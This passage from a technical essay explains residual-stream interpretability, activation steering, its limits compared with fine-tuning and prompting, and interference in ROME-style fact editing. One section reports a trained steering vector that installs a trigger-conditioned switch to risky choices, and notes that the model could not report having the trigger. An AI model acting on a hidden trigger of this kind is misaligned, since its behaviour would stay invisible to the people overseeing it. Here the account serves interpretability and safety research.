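Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, meaning that they opposed the signal from the main neurons, and the other 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between. If the MLP in the example above follows this law with a slope of −1.4 and no contribution of its own, it subtracts 1.4 in the intact model, 0.7 when the signal is at half strength and nothing when the signal is gone. On this account, the opposing components already counteract the signal in the intact model, and a deletion removes that opposition rather than triggering a new response.

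Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in this experiment. This may not contradict the 30% estimate, because swapping in the activation from another statement does not necessarily shorten the stream as a deletion does. The evidence for the law is narrower than the title suggests. It comes mainly from one task and from components selected for their connection to words about truth. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads that the researchers could test on a different task also followed the law.

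Even if the law holds generally, one still has to measure the slopes or estimate them from the trained weights. Ahmad and colleagues could predict roughly which slopes would be large from how closely a component's input weights align with the main neurons' output. A component's importance in the intact model is a poorer guide. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small by deleting the main heads and then checking which others had become more important. This method scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67.

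### Recovery from steering

Components that oppose a signal in the stream should also oppose a steering vector that resembles it. A model generating text has another way to recover, because it reads its own earlier output. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated, such as body positions during a question about probability. They took the steering vectors from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features. They added the vector at every generated token and set its strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100.

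While being steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted 7.4% of its answers partway through, with phrases such as "wait, that's not right". In 3.8% of all answers, the new attempt was better than the first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

The model seems to restart mostly because of the text. McKenzie and colleagues had the unsteered model continue from the beginnings of steered answers. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved. In the matched comparison, the steered model restarted in 2 to 3% of cases and improved about half the time. So the model doesn't need an internal detector for the vector to restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

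Earlier text explains less of what happens after a restart. With the vector still active, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance without any earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may just be more effective text than the ordinary passage, or it may engage other mechanisms. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero cut restarts by a quarter, so internal states play some part. Still, fewer than one answer in 25 recovered through a verbal restart, and the researchers did not measure recoveries without one.

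The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that this resistance will grow. A weak vector has no lasting effect because the model recovers, and a strong one makes the text incoherent. If more capable models recover from stronger vectors, the useful range between the two will narrow and may vanish. The post describes an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. Smaller models gave the wrong answer at some strengths, but the largest became incoherent before it did so.

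The author suspects that false facts are especially hard to induce, perhaps because larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. Commenters objected that the test used the simplest form of steering, and that better methods may keep working as models improve. One reported that a different method showed no clear decline in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

Larger comparisons disagree about the trend:

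- *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that the effect of steering shrank with size across three chat models. It suggests that the additional computation in larger models may "drown out" the vector.
- *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters in 16 combinations of dataset and method. The smaller model did significantly better in eight and the larger in two.
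- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite in the Pythia family. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect more than tripled, though both levelled off after 2.8 billion.

More layers leave more room both for components that oppose a vector and for components that reinforce it, so the forum argument cannot be derived from the architecture. It is an extrapolation from a few model families, and the most resistant model in these tests, Llama-3.3-70B, dates from December 2024.

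### The prediction that no axis is special

The additive structure also suggests that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. Let *R* be any rotation of the stream, so that every state *x* becomes $Rx$. To compensate, replace every matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream with $W_{\text{in}}R^\top$, and every matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to it, including the embedding, with $R\,W_{\text{out}}$. Each layer then receives

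$$(W_{\text{in}}R^\top)(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}x,$$

exactly as before, because $R^\top R$ is the identity. The numbers in the stream are all different, but the model computes the same function.

Normalisation must also commute with the rotation. RMSNorm, which most current models use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which depends only on the vector's length and so doesn't change under rotation. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. This step depends on the axes, but one can absorb the scales into the matrix that multiplies the result. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which treats the direction $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ differently from all others, but neighbouring matrices can absorb this step too. Dynamic Tanh, a proposed replacement that compresses each coordinate separately, does not commute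 with rotations.

If no axis is special, a feature should point in an arbitrary direction, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each coordinate. Setting one coordinate to zero should then do almost no harm. In trained models, however, a few fixed coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such coordinates in recent models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS, and notes that clipping the most extreme values after training often leaves a model's output close to random.

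Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, searched for the cause in models with 200 million parameters. Between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. As a general measure they used kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It should be 3 if features point in arbitrary directions, and it was far higher. They then tested the possible causes in turn:

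1. They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale. The model performed equally well, and the extreme values remained.
2. They rotated this model after training. Its loss hardly changed, so the function really is the same in other coordinates, even with the rounding errors of a real computer.
3. They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers. Kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. When every read and write had its own rotation, they nearly disappeared.

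These tests left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam adjusts the step for each weight using only that weight's past gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. If the first gradient is (1, 0), Adam takes a step proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.71, 0.71), and Adam's step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer. With plain gradient descent, as *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, one can rotate the weights, train, and rotate back without changing the result.

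Elhage, Lasenby and Olah blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. Later papers report more direct evidence. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a variant of Adam that computes its averages in rotated coordinates, which effectively removed the extreme values. *S2D* (2026) cites a comparison in which excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed much lower with plain gradient descent.

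Qiu and colleagues instead propose that the large values are useful because they control the scale of all the others. If one of 4,096 coordinates of size 1 is raised to 100, the root mean square goes from 1 to about 1.86, so RMSNorm shrinks the other coordinates to 54% of their former size. In the researchers' models, clipping values above 100 made training fail. When they added a small trained gate that could do the rescaling in place of the large values, the largest value fell from about 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly.

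The two explanations are compatible. A model may need one large component for rescaling, while Adam aligns that component with an axis. A kurtosis of about 3 does not rule out such a component, because a large component in an arbitrary direction gives the same value.

### Possible models and trained models

Both predictions start from a fact about every transformer and then assume something about the trained one. The sum of direct effects is exact for all weights. Deleting a component has exactly its direct effect, apart from normalisation, when later layers ignore that component, but training produced weights for which later layers respond. Similarly, every model has rotated versions that compute the same function, but this symmetry is a property of the whole set of models, and any one of them can still have large values along its axes.

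The same thing happens in the network $y = abx$. Doubling *a* and halving *b* doesn't change the function, so the architecture gives no reason to expect the two weights to be equal in size. Yet training with weight decay, which penalises $a^2 + b^2$, favours weights of equal size. Deriving a claim about a trained model from a symmetry therefore requires a premise about training. This is why the proof that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states included a theorem about gradient descent. Neither argument about the residual stream includes a premise about training.

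The additive picture still accounts for the whole change in the scores if one computes the direct effects from every component's output after the intervention and uses the new value of *S*. Adding up the direct effects from before the intervention gives only a first estimate, which is more accurate for interventions near the end of the network, where fewer components can respond. Compensation is also usually partial. Rushing and Nanda argue that deletion can therefore still identify most of the important components, because a few matter far more than the rest.

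The additive structure also correctly implies that a vector stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added steering vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them at progressively later layers, using two models and four word tasks. It found no evidence that adding the vector quickly produced a state that could last without it. In these tests, later layers seem to have depended on the vector remaining in the stream.

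## What adding a fixed vector can express

Steering adds the same vector *v* to the residual stream whatever the input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes this as a change to a layer's bias, so that the layer computes $Wh + (b + mv)$ instead of $Wh + b$, where *m* is the steering strength. One argument for the limits of steering is that, because a bias does not respond to the input, a steering vector should be able to shift a model's tone or topic but not install conditional behaviour, such as obeying a request only when it comes with a password.

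The argument holds only where nothing non-linear follows the vector. If one adds *v* just before the output matrix and leaves out normalisation, the score of token *t* rises by $w_t^\top v$ in every context. Even then, the softmax makes the effect on probabilities uneven. Adding 2 to one token's score raises its probability to 88% if it was 50%, but to only 0.7% if it was 0.1%.

### How a constant shift becomes conditional

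Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, where *x* is 1 if the prompt contains a password and 0 if it does not. The neuron outputs 0 in both cases. A fixed vector that adds 1 to the neuron's input on both prompts turns the function into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is 1 with the password and 0 without it. The neuron's weights already produced different values for the two prompts before the ReLU, and the vector only lowered the threshold for a nonzero output.

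Attention layers offer a second route. If *v* is added at every position just before an attention layer, then without normalisation the score between positions *i* and *j* becomes, up to the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$,

$$(q_i + W_Q v)^\top (k_j + W_K v) = q_i^\top k_j + (W_Q v)^\top k_j + (q_i + W_Q v)^\top W_K v.$$

The last term is the same for every *j*, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term depends only on what is at position *j*, as does the term through which a prefix affects attention in the second layer. A suitable vector can therefore make the model attend more to passwords, with little effect on prompts that contain none. The vector also shifts the values and everything the MLPs compute. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) therefore studies vectors added only to the queries, where the effect on attention is easier to isolate.

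Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tested the pessimistic argument almost directly. They trained a steering vector to make Gemma 3 12B choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe options otherwise. They added the vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. When they kept the vector but replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those from the unsteered model, the trigger stopped working. They call this preliminary evidence that the vector works through attention, as in the formula above. Neither the steered model nor a model fine-tuned with LoRA could report that it had such a trigger.

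In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how constant the shift from an added vector remains in later layers. They added trained vectors to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the resulting shift at each token with the average shift. One layer later, the two still pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.8. The cosine fell over further layers, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the end. So by the middle of the network, a good part of the shift depends on the input.

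### Training only the biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved how much biases can do on their own. They take a network with one hidden layer,

$$y(x) = A\,\phi(Bx + b),$$

fix *A* and *B* at random values, and choose only *b*. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, a wide enough network of this kind can approximate the function as closely as desired, with a probability as close to one as desired.

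The proof starts from an ordinary network that approximates the function. In a very large random layer, some neurons will by chance have almost the same weights as the neurons of that network. A strongly negative bias keeps a ReLU neuron at zero for every input in the range, so the biases can switch off all the other neurons in the random layer.

The proof needs enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues present it as an existence result, not a scaling result. In their experiments, much smaller networks were enough. A layer of 32,000 neurons learned seven image-classification tasks with one set of random weights and a separate set of biases for each task. On most tasks it did about as well as a fully trained network of the same size, even though it had only 32,000 trained parameters per task and the fully trained network had about 25 million.

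A steering vector has less freedom than these biases. Adding a vector $v$ to the stream before an MLP changes the neurons' inputs by $W_1 v$. In a model of width 4,096 with 16,384 neurons per MLP, the vector has only 4,096 free numbers, so it cannot set each neuron's threshold separately. The theorem shows that biases can do more than shift a network's output, but it does not prove that steering vectors can make a given language model compute an arbitrary function. A trained model's weights already compute useful things, however, so steering does not depend on useful computations arising by chance.

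### One trained vector per layer

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic argument comes from mathematics benchmarks. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) froze all the weights and trained one vector at the end of every layer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each add about 0.0016% to the model's parameters. For comparison, the paper also trained all the weights in the same way. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

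| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

In six of the seven models, steering came within one point of full tuning or did better. In the seventh, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it achieved about 70% of the gain from full tuning.

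The comparison depends on how well the full tuning was done. Other groups' fully tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78 to 82% on MATH500, one of the six benchmarks, compared with 77% for full tuning and 75% for steering in this experiment. Some of the scores before training are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 0.3% is probably due more to the expected answer format than to an inability to do mathematics.

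The vectors may only have elicited an ability the models already had. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues lean towards this view, citing earlier claims that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning already present in the base model. They regard their result as further evidence for those claims.

The follow-up by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues supports the reply. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the untrained model and full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only favour some tokens over others, just as the pessimistic argument supposes. It mainly favoured "To" as the first word of the answer. When the researchers instead put "To" at the end of each prompt, the unsteered model gained 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of what the vector had achieved, so it must already have been able to solve those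 extra problems. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector mainly favoured "Step", and the gain was smaller.

Vectors added at earlier layers did more than make certain words more likely. Adding one at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved accuracy further, mostly through the final MLP and with little change to the attention pattern. A vector trained for the point just after the last attention layer improved accuracy as much. Some vectors also worked in related models. Those trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B improved its chat version 94% as much as vectors trained on the chat version itself, but those trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the 7B chat model worse.

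A fixed vector can improve mathematical reasoning by eliciting an ability the model already has. This does not save the pessimistic argument, because the steered models still took the different steps that different problems need. The weights supply the conditional computation, and the vector makes the model use it. Full tuning gained hardly more than steering and may have elicited the same ability, so elicitation does not distinguish the two here. Testing whether vectors can teach something new would require a task that the model cannot do at all but that full tuning can teach, such as the double histogram task that prefixes failed to teach. These experiments did not include such a task.

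### Steering, fine-tuning and context compared

For a single input, any change to a weight matrix is also a change to the activations. With LoRA, a layer computes

$$(W + BA)h = Wh + B(Ah).$$

At rank one, *Ah* is a single number, so LoRA adds a fixed direction, as a steering vector does, but with a strength that depends on the input. The question is how much varying the strength helps.

In some cases, being able to add different vectors at different tokens seems to help little. Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of Gemma 3 12B with LoRA at rank 64, which allows 64 independent directions. On the tasks without a trigger, the vectors that the update added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated text, nearly all lay along one line. Steering vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on these tasks. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation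 Steering* (2026) reports that in image and video generators, a LoRA update with the same number of parameters had no detectable advantage over constant vectors.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, by Adila, Cooper and colleagues, works out when a shift in activations can stand in for fine-tuning. The paper treats the gated MLPs of current models, but the plain MLP $W_2\,\phi(W_1 z)$ shows the idea. Let $a = W_1 z$, and let $\odot$ mean multiplication entry by entry. Small changes $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ to the two matrices change the output by approximately

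$$\Delta_2\,\phi(a) + W_2\big[\phi'(a) \odot (\Delta_1 z)\big],$$

while a small shift $\delta$ of the input changes it by approximately

$$W_2\big[\phi'(a) \odot (W_1 \delta)\big].$$

The shift reproduces the effect of $\Delta_1$ if $W_1\delta = \Delta_1 z$. Its effect has no term like $\Delta_2\,\phi(a)$, so the paper recommends intervening after the MLP rather than before it. Both formulas hold only for small changes. The required shift also depends on $z$, so a constant vector that satisfies the condition for one input generally does not satisfy it for another.

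The paper's main method therefore uses small trained adapters that compute a new shift from each state. With about 0.04% of the parameters, these came within 0.2 to 0.9% of full tuning on average across six tasks. This result does not extend to constant steering vectors, for which Adila, Cooper and colleagues found an average gap of 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. Letting the vectors' strength vary with the input cut the gap from 4.7 to 1.5 points in Gemma 3 1B but did not help in Llama-3.2-1B. One of the largest gaps was on ListOps, a test with long nested lists of operations, where Qwen 3 4B scored 65% with constant vectors and 77% with full tuning.

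Even adapters that respond to the input cannot reproduce every change to the weights. For example, a layer that computes $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 unchanged. A linear adapter placed after it multiplies both results by the same number $\beta$, giving $2\beta$ and $-\beta$. Changing the weight on the ReLU to $\alpha$ gives $1+\alpha$ and −1, so the second result stays at −1 whatever $\alpha$ is. Making both changes allows the two results to be set independently. In the paper's experiments, training adapters and LoRA together often did better than training either alone, provided that the two were forced to work in perpendicular directions.

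Which matrices the fine-tuning changes also matters. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* studies this in linear attention, a simplification without the softmax. A head's output at position *i* is then $W_O \sum_j (q_i^\top k_j)\,v_j$. A rank-one update $BA$ to the output matrix always moves this output along *B*, and the same update to the value matrix always moves it along $W_O B$. An update to the query matrix instead adds

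$$W_O \sum_j (A x_i)(B^\top k_j)\,v_j,$$

which is a mixture of the values in the context, so its direction changes from one context to the next. Fine-tuning what a head writes therefore resembles steering, and fine-tuning where it looks may not. The first half of this result carries over to a single softmax layer, because updates to the value and output matrices leave the attention pattern alone. When the researchers trained all the matrices, the query and key updates contributed a meaningful part of the effect.

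Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that context, too, acts like a change to the weights. Let *z* be the vector that enters the MLP at the last position when the model sees only a question, and let $z'$ be the corresponding vector when some context comes first. Then

$$W_1 z' = \left(W_1 + \frac{W_1 (z'-z)\,z^\top}{\|z\|^2}\right) z,$$

because $z^\top z = \|z\|^2$. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. The skip connection also carries $z'-z$ past the MLP, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) accounts for this by changing the last bias as well.

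The identity is exact for any weights, but its update matrix depends on *z*. A different question generally needs a different update, so one cannot compute the update once and then discard the prompt. The difference $z'-z$ is a shift in activations, so a prompt acts on each position like a steering vector made for that position. For one input, a prompt, a vector and a weight edit can all have the same effect on a block. They differ in how that effect varies across inputs, which the equivalence does not describe.

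### The limit at large strength

One strict limit on constant vectors is that a large enough one shrinks everything else in the stream towards zero, because every layer normalises the stream before reading it. For example, take a stream of width two, with normalisation that scales each state to length one. Before steering, the inputs (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles to each other, and the steering vector is (1, 0).

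| Strength | (3, 4) after steering and normalising | (−4, 3) after steering and normalising | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.600, 0.800) | (−0.800, 0.600) | 90° |
| 10 | (0.956, 0.294) | (0.894, 0.447) | 9.5° |
| 100 | (0.9992, 0.0388) | (0.9995, 0.0312) | 0.4° |

At strength 10 the sums are (13, 4) and (6, 3), and at strength 100 they are (103, 4) and (96, 3). In general, if $h_\perp$ is the part of the state perpendicular to *v*, then for large $\lambda$

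$$\frac{h + \lambda v}{\|h + \lambda v\|} \approx \frac{v}{\|v\|} + \frac{h_\perp}{\lambda\|v\|}.$$

The input-dependent signal that reaches the later layers shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$. Their weights are fixed, so they cannot compensate by amplifying it more.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the steering vector grows, a whole transformer's next-token probabilities become the same for every prompt. Each later layer reads a normalised state, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however large the vector becomes. In the limit, the final scores are the normalised steering vector multiplied by the output matrix. This holds for all weights and requires no assumptions about training, but it does not establish the strength at which the problem starts.

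Tests on eleven language models fit the theorem. At very high strength, a few tokens related to the vector, such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy, dominated the output. The error in predicting ordinary text rose and then levelled off, as expected if the output no longer depends on the prompt.

For moderate strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a simplified model without attention or MLPs, in which every context has its own freely chosen state. They assumed that this model had learned its training data perfectly, so its prediction error was already at the minimum. Steering then raises the error in proportion to the square of the strength, at least when the strength is near zero. The error rose in the same way in the real models. Steering can still improve a model at other tasks, because this error measures only the prediction of ordinary text. The mathematics vectors, for example,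 improved accuracy a great deal.

### Which practical failures the architecture predicts

Of the failures, the theory best predicts the loss of unrelated abilities at high strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measures how much steering is possible before that loss becomes too large. Raj steered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, up and down in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj computed the vectors in the usual way and chose the layer where they affected the behaviour most. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj then chose the strength that changed the behaviour most while lowering scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Finally, Raj tested these settings on new questions without adjusting them further.

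| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed the final check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, the intended change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases. Nearly all the failures came from lost ability, although Raj cautions that the statistical criterion was strict enough to fail some harmless settings. Models that passed the check could still lose other abilities. With settings chosen for the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and more when the vector was longer relative to the stream. This trend can be predicted from the architecture, but the usable range had to be measured.

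Adding a fixed vector should also affect some inputs more than others. In the two-dimensional example, the same vector at strength 10 turns (3, 4) by 36 degrees and (−4, 3) by 117 degrees, even before any non-linear layer acts. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, most tokens related to the target become more likely and then less likely as strength increases, with the peak at a different strength in each context. Any fixed strength will therefore be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. Methods that rotate the state instead of adding to it keep its length constant, but *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* found in seven models that length also affects how stable steering is, even though direction carries most of the information about concepts.

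The theory is less informative about which behaviours respond to steering. In Raj's study, the vectors worked on multiple-choice questions but not always in free text. A judge model scored the written answers from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Sycophancy scored 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Steering in either direction lowered the refusal score and raised the hallucination score. Even when used alone, the vectors for 36 writing preferences that weakened one another in combination worked much better for some preferences than for others. Vectors taken from examples of a style could also lose effect when the task was to write a summary or an email.

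The architecture also did not predict how well steering would compare with prompting. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model write about a given concept, prompting did better than all the steering methods, even though steering can reach internal states that no prompt produces. Sparse autoencoders did particularly badly. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later got them close to LoRA on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to choose and label the features. Part of the poor result was therefore due to the choice of directions, which no theorem about adding vectors can settle.

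A vector can also succeed without doing what its construction suggests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* first demonstrates a precise intervention. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed one hidden bit in the model's internal record of the current state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. This edit was not a fixed vector, because it depended on the state it was changing.

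The researchers then tested function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model does a task from examples. One vector made Qwen turn verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama translate from English to Spanish. If such a vector recreates the state that the examples normally produce, it should work at about the same length as the change the examples cause. At that length, both vectors had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the correct states at the layer where the vector was added and every later layer. The Qwen vector reached 54% of that effect at 77 times the natural length, and the Llama vector reached 82% at 26 times. In Qwen, vectors made for other purposes worked at least as well at the same length. The test covered only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it does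 not show how common the pattern is.

Steering can work in one model and fail in another with the same architecture. The clearest example is in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, where Liu and Sreedhar looked for a direction that controls whether a model makes common reasoning errors, such as ignoring base rates. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the steering strength from +5 to −5 raised the error rate steadily from 31% to 69%. They then repeated the procedure in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason at length from a stronger model's answers. Its error rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, with no consistent trend, although a linear probe could still read the distinction from the model's states.

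Liu and Sreedhar claim only that this simple form of steering can fail in such a model, and leave open whether better calibrated or more flexible interventions would work. Results from Adila, Cooper and colleagues give some reason to think they would. Their adapters raised the GSM8K score of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller model of the same kind, from 10% to 84%, slightly more than LoRA did. The low starting score suggests that part of the gain came from learning the answer format, but the adapters clearly changed what the model did.

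## Whether many facts can be edited without damage

Unlike a steering vector, which may affect everything a model writes, a weight edit should change one fact and leave all the others alone. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) argues from the structure of the MLP that no edit can do this perfectly, so repeated editing must fail. Its formula for the side effects of an edit is correct, but later methods have edited between 10,000 and two million facts in models that could still do other tasks, as far as researchers tested them.

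### An MLP as a store of keys and values

The second matrix of an MLP, *W*, turns the activations of the hidden neurons into a vector that is added to the residual stream. On the key–value account, those activations are a key *k*, and $v = Wk$ is the value stored under that key. (These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.) When a model reads "The capital of Malaysia is", the last token of "Malaysia" produces a key, and *W* turns it into a value containing information about the country. Later layers use this information to answer.

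ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), replaces one such value in two steps. Gradient descent first searches for a new value $v_e$ that makes the model give the new answer, for example Singapore. No weights change at this stage. ROME then looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that turns the key $k_e$ into $v_e$ and disturbs the rest of the store as little as possible. If the columns of *K* and *V* are the stored keys and values, the problem is to

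$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_e = v_e.$$

The derivation assumes that the original *W* is already the best fit to the store, so that $WC = VK^\top$ with $C = KK^\top$. The constraint adds one term, giving $\hat W C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_e^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_e^\top$, and the constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

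$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_e - Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a real model, so researchers estimate *C* from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

### The interference term

To see what the edit does to another fact, multiply the new matrix by that fact's key $k_j$:

$$\hat W k_j = Wk_j + p(k_e, k_j)\,\delta_e, \qquad p(k_e,k_j) = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}, \qquad \delta_e = v_e - Wk_e.$$

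The edited fact has $p = 1$ and moves by the full change $\delta_e$, while a fact with an overlap of 0.05 moves by 5% of it. The overlap *p* is computed after $C^{-1}$ whitens the keys, which means rescaling the space so that the stored keys spread equally in every direction, so it can differ from their ordinary cosine. Suppose a store holds only the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, but *C* is diagonal with entries 200 and 2, so $k_1^\top C^{-1}k_2 = 100/200 - 1/2 = 0$ and editing one fact leaves the other unchanged.

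After *n* edits to the same matrix, item *j* has moved by

$$W_n k_j - W_0 k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad \delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i.$$

This is exact for edits of ROME's form to a single layer, because the keys depend only on earlier layers, which the edits do not change. If a fact was itself edited, only later edits can damage it, so the oldest edits are damaged most.

The drift is guaranteed to be zero only if all the overlaps are zero, which is impossible when there are more keys than hidden neurons. For *N* keys and *m* neurons, the squares of a key's overlaps with all the other keys add up, on average, to at least $N/m - 1$. Superposition therefore causes some interference. By the same calculation, typical overlaps can still be small, about $1/\sqrt{m}$ when *N* is much larger than *m*, or 0.008 for the 14,336 neurons in one MLP of Llama-3-8B.

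Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps between 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. They found nonzero overlaps in every layer of every model. The overlaps averaged about zero and most were close to zero, but a few were very large. Within a model family, larger models had less overlap. They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

The largest overlaps were in the first layer of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, where "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had an overlap of 1.00, as did "Mac OS X 10.1" and "Windows 8.1". An edit to one of these facts in that layer would change the other just as much. The names in each pair end alike, and Hu and colleagues took each key from the last token of the name. This would explain the overlaps more simply than their suggestion that the facts are closely related. The next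 pairs on their list also end alike. They are Windows 2000 with Honda S2000, at 0.13, and Final Fantasy X with Honda CBX, at 0.12. The first layer has had little chance to bring in the rest of the name, so these pairs are weak evidence about the later layers that ROME edits.

### Whether the interference adds up

Hu and colleagues write that the interference will "accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". Suppose every overlap has a size of 0.05 and every edit moves its own value by one unit. After 1,000 edits, an unrelated value has drifted by 50 units if all the contributions have the same sign. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical drift is only $0.05\sqrt{1000} \approx 1.6$ units. The smaller figure is more plausible because the average overlap they measured was about zero.

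A slight bias would still eventually outgrow the random drift. If the contributions also have a steady part of 0.005 in one direction, that part overtakes the random part after about 100 edits and reaches 5 units after 1,000. Random drift also grows without limit, so enough edits of constant size will still eventually do damage. But if linear growth would use up some tolerance after *n* edits, random drift would typically take about $n^2$ edits to do so.

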